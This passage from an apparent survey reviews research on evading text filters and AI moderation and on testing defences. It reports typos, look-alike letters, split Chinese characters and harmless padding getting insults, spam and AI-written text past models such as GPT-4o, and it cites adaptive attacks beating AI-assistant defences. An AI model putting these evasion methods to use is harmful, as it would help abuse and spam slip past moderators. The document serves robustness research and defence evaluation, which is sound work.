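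The recogniser was later defeated by attacks that were allowed more edits. Jones and colleagues allowed a typo in every word, which increased the average number of possible versions of a short film review from 5 million to 10<sup>97</sup>. Charmer beat the recogniser even under the recogniser's restrictions on which characters to change, but it could make up to ten edits. Neither result contradicts what Pruthi and colleagues measured. Limiting Charmer to two edits under the same restrictions would test their claim more fairly.

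Charmer's success against robust encodings doesn't show that the defence never worked, because Charmer changed first letters and inserted spaces, which are outside the limits the defence was built for. The exhaustive check has already settled whether the defence works within those limits.

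## Are filters built on large language models still fooled by simple changes?

Most of the evidence so far comes from BERT and similar classifiers. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, handle misspelt spam much better. But models from 2026 still make more mistakes when people alter Chinese characters, and moderation systems often miss harmful phrases surrounded by harmless text. The small filters that many phones and websites use are still easy to fool with a typo or a split word.

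An operator can turn a large language model into a filter just by instructing it to label each message as spam or not spam. The operator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled messages.

Large language models learn from huge amounts of text, including informal writing full of misspellings, and can use the rest of a message to work out a garbled word. This gives good reason to expect them to handle typos. But most still use subword tokens, which break up misspelt words just as BERT's do.

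### Misspelt spam

*SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested six large language models on spam text messages, using the same nine kinds of change that Salman and colleagues later tried on BERT. The table shows the share of spam that four of the models caught and the share of legitimate messages they wrongly flagged in a separate test. Mixtral had been fine-tuned on labelled messages, while the other three were given only an instruction.

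| Model | Legitimate messages flagged | Unaltered spam caught | Inserted spaces | Inserted letters | Letters from other alphabets | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.2% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 1.0% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V2 | 0.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

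None of the nine changes lowered GPT-4's score, but BERT missed more than half of the spam written with letters from other alphabets. The results for GPT-4 and Mixtral are the most convincing because both models raised few false alarms. Llama 2 flagged more than half of all legitimate messages, so it would have caught most altered spam whether or not it could process the altered text.

DeepSeek did worse on only two of the nine changes: invisible characters, which an operator can delete before the model reads the message, and reversed text, which does not survive delivery. On the other seven, it caught more of the altered spam than of the unaltered spam. It may have treated misspellings as a sign of spam, which would be a problem for people who type badly. The study altered only spam, so it doesn't show how often the models would flag a misspelt but legitimate message.

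The altered messages may also have been unusually easy to recognise. GPT-4 caught 98.7% of them before they were changed, but only 85.7% of the spam in the study's main test when it had no examples to learn from. A typo might be more likely to fool the model when it is already unsure about a message. The researchers also appear not to have searched for the changes most likely to fool each model, so these results are a better guide to careless spammers than to persistent ones.

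### Misspelt abuse

*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 moderation systems, some of them general language models and others dedicated filters. It used short harmful sentences, such as insults and threats, altered with DeepWordBug and two other published attacks.

They report the share of altered sentences that each system missed, but this includes sentences the system would have missed anyway. The table therefore also gives the share of unaltered sentences missed, which ranged widely across five categories of harm:

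| System | Unaltered sentences missed, by category | Missed after DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% to 8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0% to 11% | 9.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3% to 22% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% to 25% | 20.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 2% to 25% | 22.5% |
| Perspective | 6% to 38% | 32.4% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11% to 39% | 32.9% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 25% to 55% | 38.2% |

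In every row, the figure for misspelt sentences falls within the range for unaltered ones. The same is true of the other two systems with a breakdown by category. The three attacks also produced nearly identical results on each system, which would be unlikely if the alterations were causing most of the misses. Yang and colleagues describe the attacks as moderately successful, but their figures are also consistent with the attacks having almost no effect.

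The choice of filter made a much bigger difference. The smallest system, ShieldGemma 2B, missed 62.3% of the altered sentences, while GPT-4o missed 9.2%. ShieldGemma 2B may be bad at recognising this kind of abuse however it is spelt.

### Altered Chinese characters

The newest models in these studies did worse on Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models had to label each text as hostile towards a group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or too unclear to judge.

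Chinese characters are often made of smaller parts, so an attacker can alter them in more ways than the letters of an English word. The researchers either split characters into their parts, so that 加 ("add") became 力口, or replaced parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified the originals 99% of the time.

The models found them harder. Across 176,916 comparisons between an original and an altered text, accuracy fell by 5.0 percentage points. The models missed 6.1 points more of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 4.7 points more of the others. The damage depended on which part of the text had changed:

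| Part of the text altered | Fall in accuracy | Correct answers that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only words that matter to the label | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Only the other words | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the models kept only 75.7% of their correct answers overall. Accuracy fell by only five points because many wrong answers became right. On a smaller, balanced set of texts, the models correctly labelled about 65% of the originals. At that rate, losing 24.3% of the correct answers would lower accuracy by about 16 points, so wrong answers that became right must have offset about 11 points of the loss. Altering the characters therefore made the models' answers less stable as well as less accurate.

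Part of the instability probably comes from the labels. Two people labelled every text independently, and their agreement was only fair, so many of the texts must have been borderline. But some of the original texts already contained disguised spellings, so the experiment may understate the difference between ordinary and disguised text.

Warning the models that writers might be disguising characters helped very little. On the balanced set, it raised the share of correct answers that stayed correct from 76.2% to 77.6% for symbols from other scripts, and from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters. Giving the models a picture of the text instead of the text itself raised the share to 80.7% for symbols from other scripts, presumably because the models could use the symbols' shapes, but lowered it to 78.1% for split characters.

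An earlier study, *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025), reported larger losses. Altered text lowered the average detection rate of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by more than 20%, and GPT-4o's rate also fell. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 59% with instructions in Chinese and as low as 40% with instructions in English. The two studies used different alterations and different measures of success, so comparing them doesn't show whether models improved.

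Any model will also fail to understand text that is garbled enough. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) found that five open-weight models often failed to understand heavily disguised text at all.

None of these studies tested a model released in the autumn of 2026, and the tests on English text used older models than the main test on Chinese text. The studies therefore don't show how well the best current models read misspelt English, although GPT-4's results on spam suggest that they would do well.

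### Are larger models harder to fool?

GPT-4 did better than BERT against changes that were not tailored to GPT-4. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that instead tests misinformation filters against attackers who search for their weak points. A later revision of the paper added two sizes of Gemma, an open-weight language model from Google.

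BODEGA covers four tasks: recognising heavily biased news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. Attackers can see the classifier's confidence scores and make as many queries as they like. The benchmark gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

score = label changed (1 or 0) × similarity in meaning × similarity in characters

An attack therefore gets a high score if it often fools the classifier and makes only small changes. For each classifier, the table shows the highest average score among eight attacks used to try to get misinformation past it. A higher score means the classifier was easier to fool. BiLSTM is a small neural network without BERT's earlier training on general text, and the number after Gemma is its size in billions of parameters.

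| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| False claims | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern language models are often more vulnerable than smaller, older ones. On false claims, the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT. But on biased news, Gemma 7B was by far the hardest classifier to fool. The best attack needed about 2,300 queries per article against Gemma 7B, compared with about 750 against BERT.

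The conclusion also depends on how BODEGA defines success. In a second version of the test, any change to the classifier's answer counted as a success, including a change from "credible" to "not credible". Gemma 7B was then harder to fool than BERT on biased news and propaganda, about as hard to fool on rumours, and clearly easier to fool only on false claims.

The models differed in training as well as size. To save computing power, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with a method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters, whereas they trained BERT in the usual way. The results are therefore good evidence that a larger model is not automatically more robust, but weaker evidence that size makes a model more vulnerable.

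They are even weaker evidence about simple changes. The strongest attacks mostly replaced whole words. Averaged over the four classifiers, BERT-Attack changed the answer on 62% to 90% of texts, depending on the task, while DeepWordBug's character edits changed it on only 19% to 33%. The score also falls sharply when an attack adds padding. Adding nine copies of "peace" to "What a foolish plan" adds 54 characters to the original 19, so the character similarity is only 0.26. The trick could not score higher than that even if it worked every time, although any reader would still understand the insult.

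In a follow-up study, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) improved one of the word-based attacks until it fooled classifiers more than 99% of the time. The classifiers it fooled included a version of RoBERTa with adversarial training. The study didn't test a large language model, so it doesn't show whether newer ones share Gemma's weaknesses.

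### The filters people actually use

Running a large language model on every message is expensive, so many operators choose something smaller. Salman and colleagues tested three spam-filtering phone apps by sending them real text messages from a new SIM card, which had no reputation for the apps to judge. They also downloaded spam filters that other developers had published, including one based on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. The table gives the share of spam each filter caught, with the researchers' own BERT for comparison:

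| Filter | Unaltered | Inserted spaces | Replaced words | Letters from other alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 89.6% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 41.2% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 79.3% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 40.4% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 78.5% | 51.4% | 68.6% | 42.7% |
| DistilBERT (downloaded) | 97.7% | 65.8% | 79.8% | 31.9% |
| RoBERTa (downloaded) | 99.7% | 58.7% | 76.0% | 17.6% |
| BERT (researchers' own) | 99.0% | 94.1% | 97.2% | 41.3% |

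Splitting words harmed every filter in the table more than replacing them did, even though a program that inserts spaces is much easier to build than one that finds suitable replacement words. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports a similar result for HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language. After training on disguised Korean text, HateBERT still misclassified 35% of texts with altered spacing or syllables, compared with 27% of those with sound-alike spellings. The paper attributes this to disrupted token boundaries.

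Size alone can't explain why the published filters did so badly. RoBERTa is at least as large as BERT, but the published RoBERTa filter caught only 58.7% of spam with inserted spaces, compared with 94.1% for the researchers' own BERT filter. The researchers had trained BERT on about 57,000 recent and varied messages, but they didn't know what data the other developers had used. A small filter with good training data may therefore work well against typos, though not necessarily against look-alike letters.

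An operator can strengthen small filters by running several and flagging a message if any of them classifies it as spam. Salman and colleagues combined BERT with two other classifiers, an LSTM and fastText, that process words differently. The combination caught 83.4% of the spam with letters from other alphabets, about twice as much as BERT alone. But BERT wrongly flagged 0.3% of legitimate messages and the LSTM 2.9%, so the combination must wrongly flag at least 2.9%, nearly ten times as many as BERT. The operator could avoid most of these extra false alarms by converting look-alike letters to ordinary ones before classifying messages.

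### Harmless text around a harmful message

Padding differs from misspelling because it leaves every word easy to read. A language model told to flag any message that contains an insult could, in principle, ignore the padding, but it might still judge the text as a whole, as older classifiers do.

The evidence that padding works is clearest for older models. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters based on BERT and GPT-2, a small 2019 predecessor of GPT-4, on spam emails padded with well-chosen words or sentences. In the worst cases, the filters caught none of the spam.

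The additions worked best near the start of an email. The study attributes this to the models using what they read first to interpret what comes later. That is plausible for GPT-2, which reads from left to right, but less so for BERT, which uses the words on both sides of each token. Another possible reason is that the models' length limits cut off words added at the end of long emails, as BERT's limit probably did to ROCKET's padding on news articles. But a spammer who puts harmless text first may lose the reader's attention before the sales pitch.

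The best evidence on newer systems comes from Yang and colleagues, who also placed harmful phrases inside harmless text in a way that people could still notice. About 92% of readers recognised the harmful content in the version they tested most closely. The ten systems for which they give a breakdown missed at least 83% of these texts in every category of harm. GPT-4o missed more than 95%, although it caught 89% to 100% of the same kinds of content when that content appeared on its own.

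The result shows that a filter can handle typos almost perfectly and still fail on correctly spelt text. It doesn't show that GPT-4o would overlook an insult followed by 180 copies of "peace", because this attack went beyond ordinary padding by giving readers visual cues that the systems did not receive. None of these studies tried the simpler attack on GPT-4 or a later model.

### Detectors of AI-written text

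Teachers and publishers use another kind of text classifier to judge whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. Someone who wants AI-written text to pass as human can paraphrase all of it, but replacing a few letters with look-alike characters is simpler and takes almost no effort.

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested both on a detector based on RoBERTa. The detector handled paraphrased text well, but look-alike letters from other alphabets often fooled it:

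| Characters replaced | Average number per text | AI-written texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 15 | 87% |
| 10% | 30 | 68% |
| 15% | 45 | 60% |
| 20% | 60 | 59% |
| 30% | 89 | 59% |

According to the study, look-alike letters fool the detector because they turn common tokens into rare ones, which it has learned little about. Paraphrasing produces ordinary words, which the detector can still recognise as typical of AI. The damage levelled off at about 20%, perhaps because most words by then contained an unfamiliar letter.

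Developers can prepare a detector for such changes. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) adjusts one for eleven kinds of edit, including misspellings, synonyms, added spaces, look-alike letters and inserted paragraphs. The detector uses a language model to measure how predictable each token is, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. A few misspelt words can be unpredictable enough to make an AI-written text look human, so the method can limit how much any one token counts.

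The best cap varied with the edit. After tuning, the researchers used a cap for most of the eleven edits, including misspellings and added spaces, but no cap for look-alike letters or invisible spaces. These last two edits change many of a text's tokens while barely changing how it looks to a reader. A cap reduces the influence of a few odd tokens, so it probably can't help when most of the tokens are odd.

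Cleaning the text first, much as Le and colleagues did with abusive comments, is likely to work better against those two edits. Few people mix Cyrillic letters into English words by accident, so a cleaning program could also warn a teacher that someone may have tampered with the text.

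## How should a defence be tested?

Suppose the operator of a comment section wants to keep out insults, and a vendor offers an attack detector that catches 86% of altered texts. That figure could be accurate but of little use, because it depends on which attacks the vendor ran, how many attempts each one had, and whether the altered texts were still insulting. It also doesn't measure how many ordinary comments the detector flags.

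### Setting the rules

The operator should first write down what the attacker wants, can change and can observe. Here, the attacker wants a recognisable insult to appear on the site, can type anything the site accepts, and sees only whether the comment appears. The operator should also write down the site's limits, because ROCKET's padding is a threat only where people can post long comments.

Carlini and colleagues point out that a test's purpose determines its method. Testing whether a particular spam detector is protected from people who can't access the model requires a very different method from measuring the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision.

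The operator should set the restrictions on attacks before seeing any results, because they can greatly affect the defence's score. Robust encodings stopped nearly every attack that followed five restrictions on typos, but stopped none when Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed all five.

It helps to test a defence against two perturbation sets, because no program can list every text that a reader would recognise as the same insult. The first set is narrow and exact, such as every version of a comment with up to two typos, so a program can search it thoroughly. The second contains anything that people still read as the same insult, and only people can decide what belongs in it. The operator should report the results for the two sets separately.

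The test texts should come from the site itself. ROCKET fooled BERT on nearly all the computer-written reviews but hardly any of the spam, so an attack's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another. Film reviews are a bad substitute for insults because padding can change a review's correct label. The operator also needs plenty of ordinary comments, including some with slang, dialect and unusual names, to measure how many the defence blocks by mistake.

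### Choosing the attacks

It makes sense to start with simple attacks such as typos, split words, missing spaces, look-alike letters and padding. The tester should run each one separately and in combination. Separate runs would have shown whether the padding or the typos got ROCKET's tweets through.

The next source is messages that people wrote to get past a filter. The site's own records are ideal, because they contain comments that the filter let through and moderators later removed. Some of these will use tricks that no researcher has listed. But they fooled an earlier filter, so replaying them doesn't search for the new filter's weak points. They also go out of date. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, warn that adversarial test sets can become obsolete as models change, and propose checking whether people still do well on them while models don't.

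A defence has to pass these tests, because someone could exploit each failure without any skill. But passing isn't enough, because a designer can prepare for a known list of tests. The designer of the toy filter could make it delete repeated words and add "fooilsh" to its list of insults. The filter would then block both of the simple attacks that beat it before, but "foolihs" would still get through.

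Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* makes the same point with ciphers. If an attack breaks a cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, the designer can shift the letters four places instead. After running out of shifts, the designer can scramble the alphabet in any of 26! ways (about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>). Each change stops the previous attack but leaves the cipher insecure. Carlini adds that well over half of more than 200 papers on defences had already introduced a defence that works against existing attacks, so another such result is not an advance.

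Holding some attacks back from the published list makes it harder to tailor a defence to the test. The tester should hold back whole kinds of change, such as all changes to spacing, because new examples of a familiar kind are too easy for the defence to handle. Yet even within one kind, steering sentences, Khan and P's cleaning program worked much better on the sentences it was built for than on unseen ones.

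The last attack should be adaptive. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. They compare it to the final evaluation of a model on test data. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. For example, a tester who knows that FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms could look for ways to split an insult into common words.

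Tramèr and colleagues regard a test against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as only a sanity check. An adaptive attack should almost always do much better than one that ignores the defence. If it doesn't, the tester has probably designed the adaptive attack badly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives non-adaptive attacks slightly more credit, describing them as a valuable baseline.

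*RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers, combines fixed and adaptive tests. It runs the AutoAttack package on every model so that the scores are comparable. It also accepts adaptive evaluations from outsiders, to discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack. Text filters could be tested in a similar way, with typing tricks as the fixed test.

People can also carry out adaptive attacks. In human red-teaming, the operator asks a group of people to get messages past the filter by any means the rules allow. Le and colleagues found no fixed rules behind the ways people respell words, so human testers are likely to try changes that a program would miss. The testers should see only what a real user would see, and the operator should record every attempt, including failed ones.

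Red-teaming's main weakness is that its results depend on who takes part. Even if twenty bored testers fail to fool the classifier, a determined spammer may still succeed. A tester's success is more informative, especially if a programmer then turns the trick into a rule and applies it to several hundred texts. This shows whether the trick works generally or only on one comment.

### Counting attempts

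*From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a score depends on the number of attempts. The paper shares many authors with ROCKET. It introduces RobTest, a testing toolkit that covers eight kinds of change, including typos, look-alike characters, sound-alike spellings, synonyms and irrelevant sentences.

RobTest generates at least 100 altered versions of each text at each degree of alteration. It reports the average share of versions that the classifier gets right and the share of texts for which the classifier gets every version right. The table gives the results for RoBERTa on one-sentence film reviews with typos. The random attack picks words without using the classifier's output, while the guided attack uses its confidence scores to find important words.

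| Degree of alteration | Random, average | Random, every version right | Guided, average | Guided, every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 29.7% |

At the lightest degree, a single random attempt rarely works, but someone who can try 100 versions will succeed on most texts. The guided attack does more damage per attempt but finds errors in fewer texts. The researchers suggest this is because it changes only certain important words, which leaves it fewer versions to try. A tester who ran only the guided attack would have reported 66.3% robust accuracy when the true figure was at most 35.5%.

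You can't predict the result of many attempts from the single-attempt rate. If each version of a text had an independent 90.1% chance of being labelled correctly, the chance of getting all 100 right would be 0.901<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.003%. But the classifier labelled all 100 versions correctly for 35.5% of the texts, so the errors must be concentrated in the more vulnerable texts.

The operator should therefore plot the success rate against the number of queries, for example at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, because the defence that works better against a casual commenter may work worse against a persistent one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adopted curves for image classifiers on the grounds that the usual measures were too simple.

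RobTest also condenses its results into one score, working from the heaviest alteration to the lightest:

V<sub>t</sub> = βV<sub>t−1</sub> + (1 − β)θ<sub>t</sub>

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the accuracy at each degree of alteration. With β at 0.5, the lightest alteration makes up half of the final score. Heavier alterations count for less because they are more likely to change a text's meaning. That is sensible for typos but not for padding, because an insulting text remains insulting however many harmless words are added to the end. The score also depends on how θ is measured. The same classifier scores 82.7 if θ is the average accuracy under random typos and 21.4 if it is the worst-case accuracy.

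When a test includes several attacks, Athalye and colleagues suggest counting the best attack on each text. Suppose typos fool a filter on 30 of 100 insults, and padding fools it on 40 others. The more successful attack has a success rate of 40%, but an attacker who can use either will succeed on 70%. In the notation used earlier, with *a(s)* for the text that attack *a* produces, the robust accuracy to report is

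E<sub>s</sub> [ min<sub>a</sub> 1(C(a(s)) = y) ]

which is 30% in this example.

### Asking people what the texts mean

An attack's success rate should count only texts that still do what the attacker wanted. In the RobTest study, human annotators judged 20.0% of texts valid from a synonym attack, 25.5% from an attack that chose substitutes to fit the context, and 31.5% from a typo attack. Automatic filters based on grammar, sentence similarity and predictability did not reliably identify the invalid ones.

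The operator can draw a random sample of the texts that got past the whole defence and ask people who haven't seen the originals whether each one is insulting. The sample has to come from those texts because a defence may stop texts that are still insulting at a different rate from texts that aren't. If an attack gets 80% of its texts through and a quarter of those are still insulting, its useful success rate is 20%.

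For fake reviews and phishing, the judges should also rate how suspicious each text looks. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) argue for a scale instead of a yes-or-no answer in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. A reader might forgive "gaced" for "graced" as a typo but find "complied with the kind of social textures" much stranger. The judges need to see unaltered texts too. In earlier data that Tonni and colleagues discuss, half the judges thought a computer had altered one review that was unaltered.

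### How many texts are enough?

FGWS's detection rate of 73.68% for TextFooler on Amazon-LB fits 14 detections in 19 texts. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with such a count. For an observed rate *p* in *n* texts, with *z* = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 14/19 and *n* = 19, the interval is centred on 0.697 and extends 0.185 either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 88%. This sample is too small to distinguish a detector that catches half of attacks from one that catches seven in eight.

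The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small samples. If the detector had caught all 19 texts, that formula would give a range of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 83% to 100%. It takes roughly 300 texts to narrow the interval for a rate of 74% to about five percentage points either side.

Both formulas assume that the texts are independent. Three hundred comments that all use one red-teamer's favourite trick contain less information than 300 varied ones, so the true uncertainty would be larger than either formula gives.

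### Counting false alarms

A detector only helps with messages that the classifier has passed. Suppose it receives a million of these, of which 1% are altered. Suppose also that it catches 30% of the altered messages, as FGWS did with ROCKET's tweets, and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the limit that Mozes and colleagues set when tuning FGWS.

| | Altered | Unaltered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
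| Flagged | 3,000 | 99,000 | 102,000 |
| Not flagged | 7,000 | 891,000 | 898,000 |
| All messages | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only one alarm in 34 is genuine. If a moderator spends 20 seconds on each alarm, checking them all takes about 567 hours, and 7,000 altered messages still remain on the site.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would make alarms more reliable than raising the detection rate would. If the detection rate rose to 86%, the detector would catch 8,600 altered messages, but 92% of its alarms would still be false. If the detection rate stayed at 30% and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the detector would raise 990 false alarms, and about three-quarters of all its alarms would be genuine.

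Assuming a false-alarm rate of 10% is not especially pessimistic. Rusert's results imply that FGWS flagged between 8% and 24% of unaltered texts in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, and 51% in the other.

The operator should test the classifier and detector together and report two results: the share of altered insults that appear on the site, and the share of ordinary comments that either component blocks or delays. Separate scores can be misleading, because the attack that most often fools the classifier may not be the one that most often gets past both.

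An attacker may also deliberately cause false alarms, as Rusert's RedHerring does. It finds the word that matters most to the classifier and tries inserting words suggested by BERT beside it. If none works, it keeps the one that affects the detector most and moves on to another word. Besides reducing the accuracy of FGWS, RedHerring lowered that of two other detectors by an average of 39 percentage points.

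Three people then read texts alongside the classifier's and detector's answers, and judged whether an attack was taking place. They agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts altered by PWWS, but only 41% of those altered by RedHerring. The test used only 40 texts of each kind.

Whether RedHerring causes false alarms depends partly on the definition. The detector correctly flagged texts that had been altered, but Rusert counts these alarms as false because the classifier was not fooled. In the proposed system, the site can reject anything the classifier blocks and sends only the remaining texts to the detector. Hate speech that the classifier recognises might therefore never reach a moderator, so an attacker who wanted to waste moderators' time would have to use harmless comments.

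Rusert's remedy is to ignore an alarm when the classifier is very confident. With a threshold of about 90%, FGWS's accuracy on news texts altered by RedHerring rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while its detection of PWWS fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. But an attacker who knows about the rule could keep searching until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong answer. The PWWS texts were not designed to do this, so an attack that was might evade detection much more often.

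### What researchers test now

*Auto-ART* (2026) argues that defences keep failing because of how researchers evaluate them as well as for technical reasons. Recent work on text gives some support to this view:

| Study | Tasks | Attacks | Human check of altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobTest (2023) | Film reviews, news topics, abusive comments | Eight kinds, including typos and irrelevant sentences | Validity |
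| RedHerring (2025) | Film reviews, news topics | PWWS, RedHerring | Whether an attack was taking place |
| *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) | Film reviews, paraphrases, inference, common-sense questions | TextFooler, TextBugger | None reported |
| GAversary (2026) | Film reviews, news topics | GAversary, BAE, A2T | None reported |

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compare seven existing defences and one of their own on six datasets. They use entire test sets, whereas many studies use small samples, and they report how many queries the attacks need. But none of the tasks involves spam, abuse or leaked secrets, and neither of the two attacks adds padding. They chose older attacks partly because the TextAttack library includes only methods from before 2021. They left out large language models because two small ones had been less accurate than BERT and its relatives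 on unaltered text.

Wang and Lin's results also need a check for misleading confidence scores. Their own defence, which trains the classifier at a high temperature, raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 49.4% on one set of film reviews. Raina and colleagues had found that overconfidence alone could produce an apparent gain of this size, and that high-temperature training gave a real gain of only eight points once the attacker rescaled the scores. Wang and Lin ran both attacks with default settings and don't mention rescaling, so much of their 40-point gain could disappear under an attacker who rescales.

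*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduces GAversary, an attack that maintains a population of altered texts and combines the most successful ones, guided by the classifier's raw scores. On film reviews, GAversary cut BERT's accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5%, but GAversary changed 21% of the words. In one review, it changed "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping".

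Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for security tests in fields such as finance and medicine, where finding the most weaknesses may matter more than realism. That is reasonable if the altered texts keep their meaning, since an unrealistic text can still reveal a real error. But their only check on meaning was an automatic similarity score, and the attack repeatedly replaced "the" with "per", so some of its successes may be texts that no longer have a clear correct label.

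### Which attacker should the test imitate?

Advocates of worst-case testing argue that nobody can predict the next attack, so a defence should face attackers who understand it and try hard to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences for AI assistants, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. It concludes that evaluations should use such attackers and give them considerable resources.

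Every available filter often performs terribly in the worst case. At an alteration degree of 0.2, RoBERTa correctly classified every randomly misspelt version of only 2.1% of texts. If a rival filter scored 1.5%, the difference would not help an operator choose between them. Chen and colleagues added average accuracy to RobTest partly for this reason.

Others, including Chen and colleagues in the ROCKET paper, would start from what attackers actually do. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) after examining deployed systems with millions of users. They found unsophisticated attacks were more likely than elaborate ones and just as hard to stop.

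But attackers use what works today, and will change their methods as filters learn to ignore the current tricks. Records of past attacks also leave out the ones that nobody noticed. Evtimov and colleagues themselves criticise benchmarks that assume the attacker's abilities are fixed, because real attackers adapt. An elaborate attack may also be easier than a simple one, as Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues found with one component of Gmail's malware scanning in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025).

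A third group would spend less effort on the classifier and more on the system around it. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, calculate when a robust classifier is worth its loss of accuracy. Let *A* be the ordinary classifier's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, that attacks give the robust one no extra trouble, and that all errors cost the same. The two classifiers then break even when

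z = A × p

If the ordinary classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. Certified training lowered the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' classifier from 89% to 81%, so by the same calculation it would be worth using only if more than 9% of texts were attacks.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the certified classifier breaks even when about 1% of texts are attacks. The share of attacks is also unlikely to stay constant, because others will copy a trick that works. Some defences reduce accuracy very little, such as deleting all spaces before a character-based classifier processes the text.

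Controls outside the classifier include rate limits, account checks and human review. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the system. The researchers suggest that a system should stop responding after several failed attempts. The aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, even if it remains possible.

A limit of ten attempts would seriously hinder TextFooler, which needs far more on average even to attack a single sentence. But an attacker can get around the limit by spreading attempts over many accounts, and it wouldn't stop a spammer who already has padding that works. Human review is also limited, because moderators can't read 102,000 alarms.

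These controls need adaptive tests as well. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) studied image systems that respond to suspicious queries, and found that adaptive attacks worked much better against them than ordinary attacks. The systems worked best when they adapted too. Adversarial training added only limited robustness, and in practice it mainly made attackers use more queries or larger changes.

An operator can combine the three approaches by using the site's controls to decide how many attempts the attacker gets in the test. If each account gets ten attempts a day, the tester should measure how many insults get through with one account, ten accounts and a hundred, first with common typing tricks and then with an adaptive attack. If the filter holds at ten attempts but fails at a hundred, the operator needs to know how easily one person can open ten accounts.
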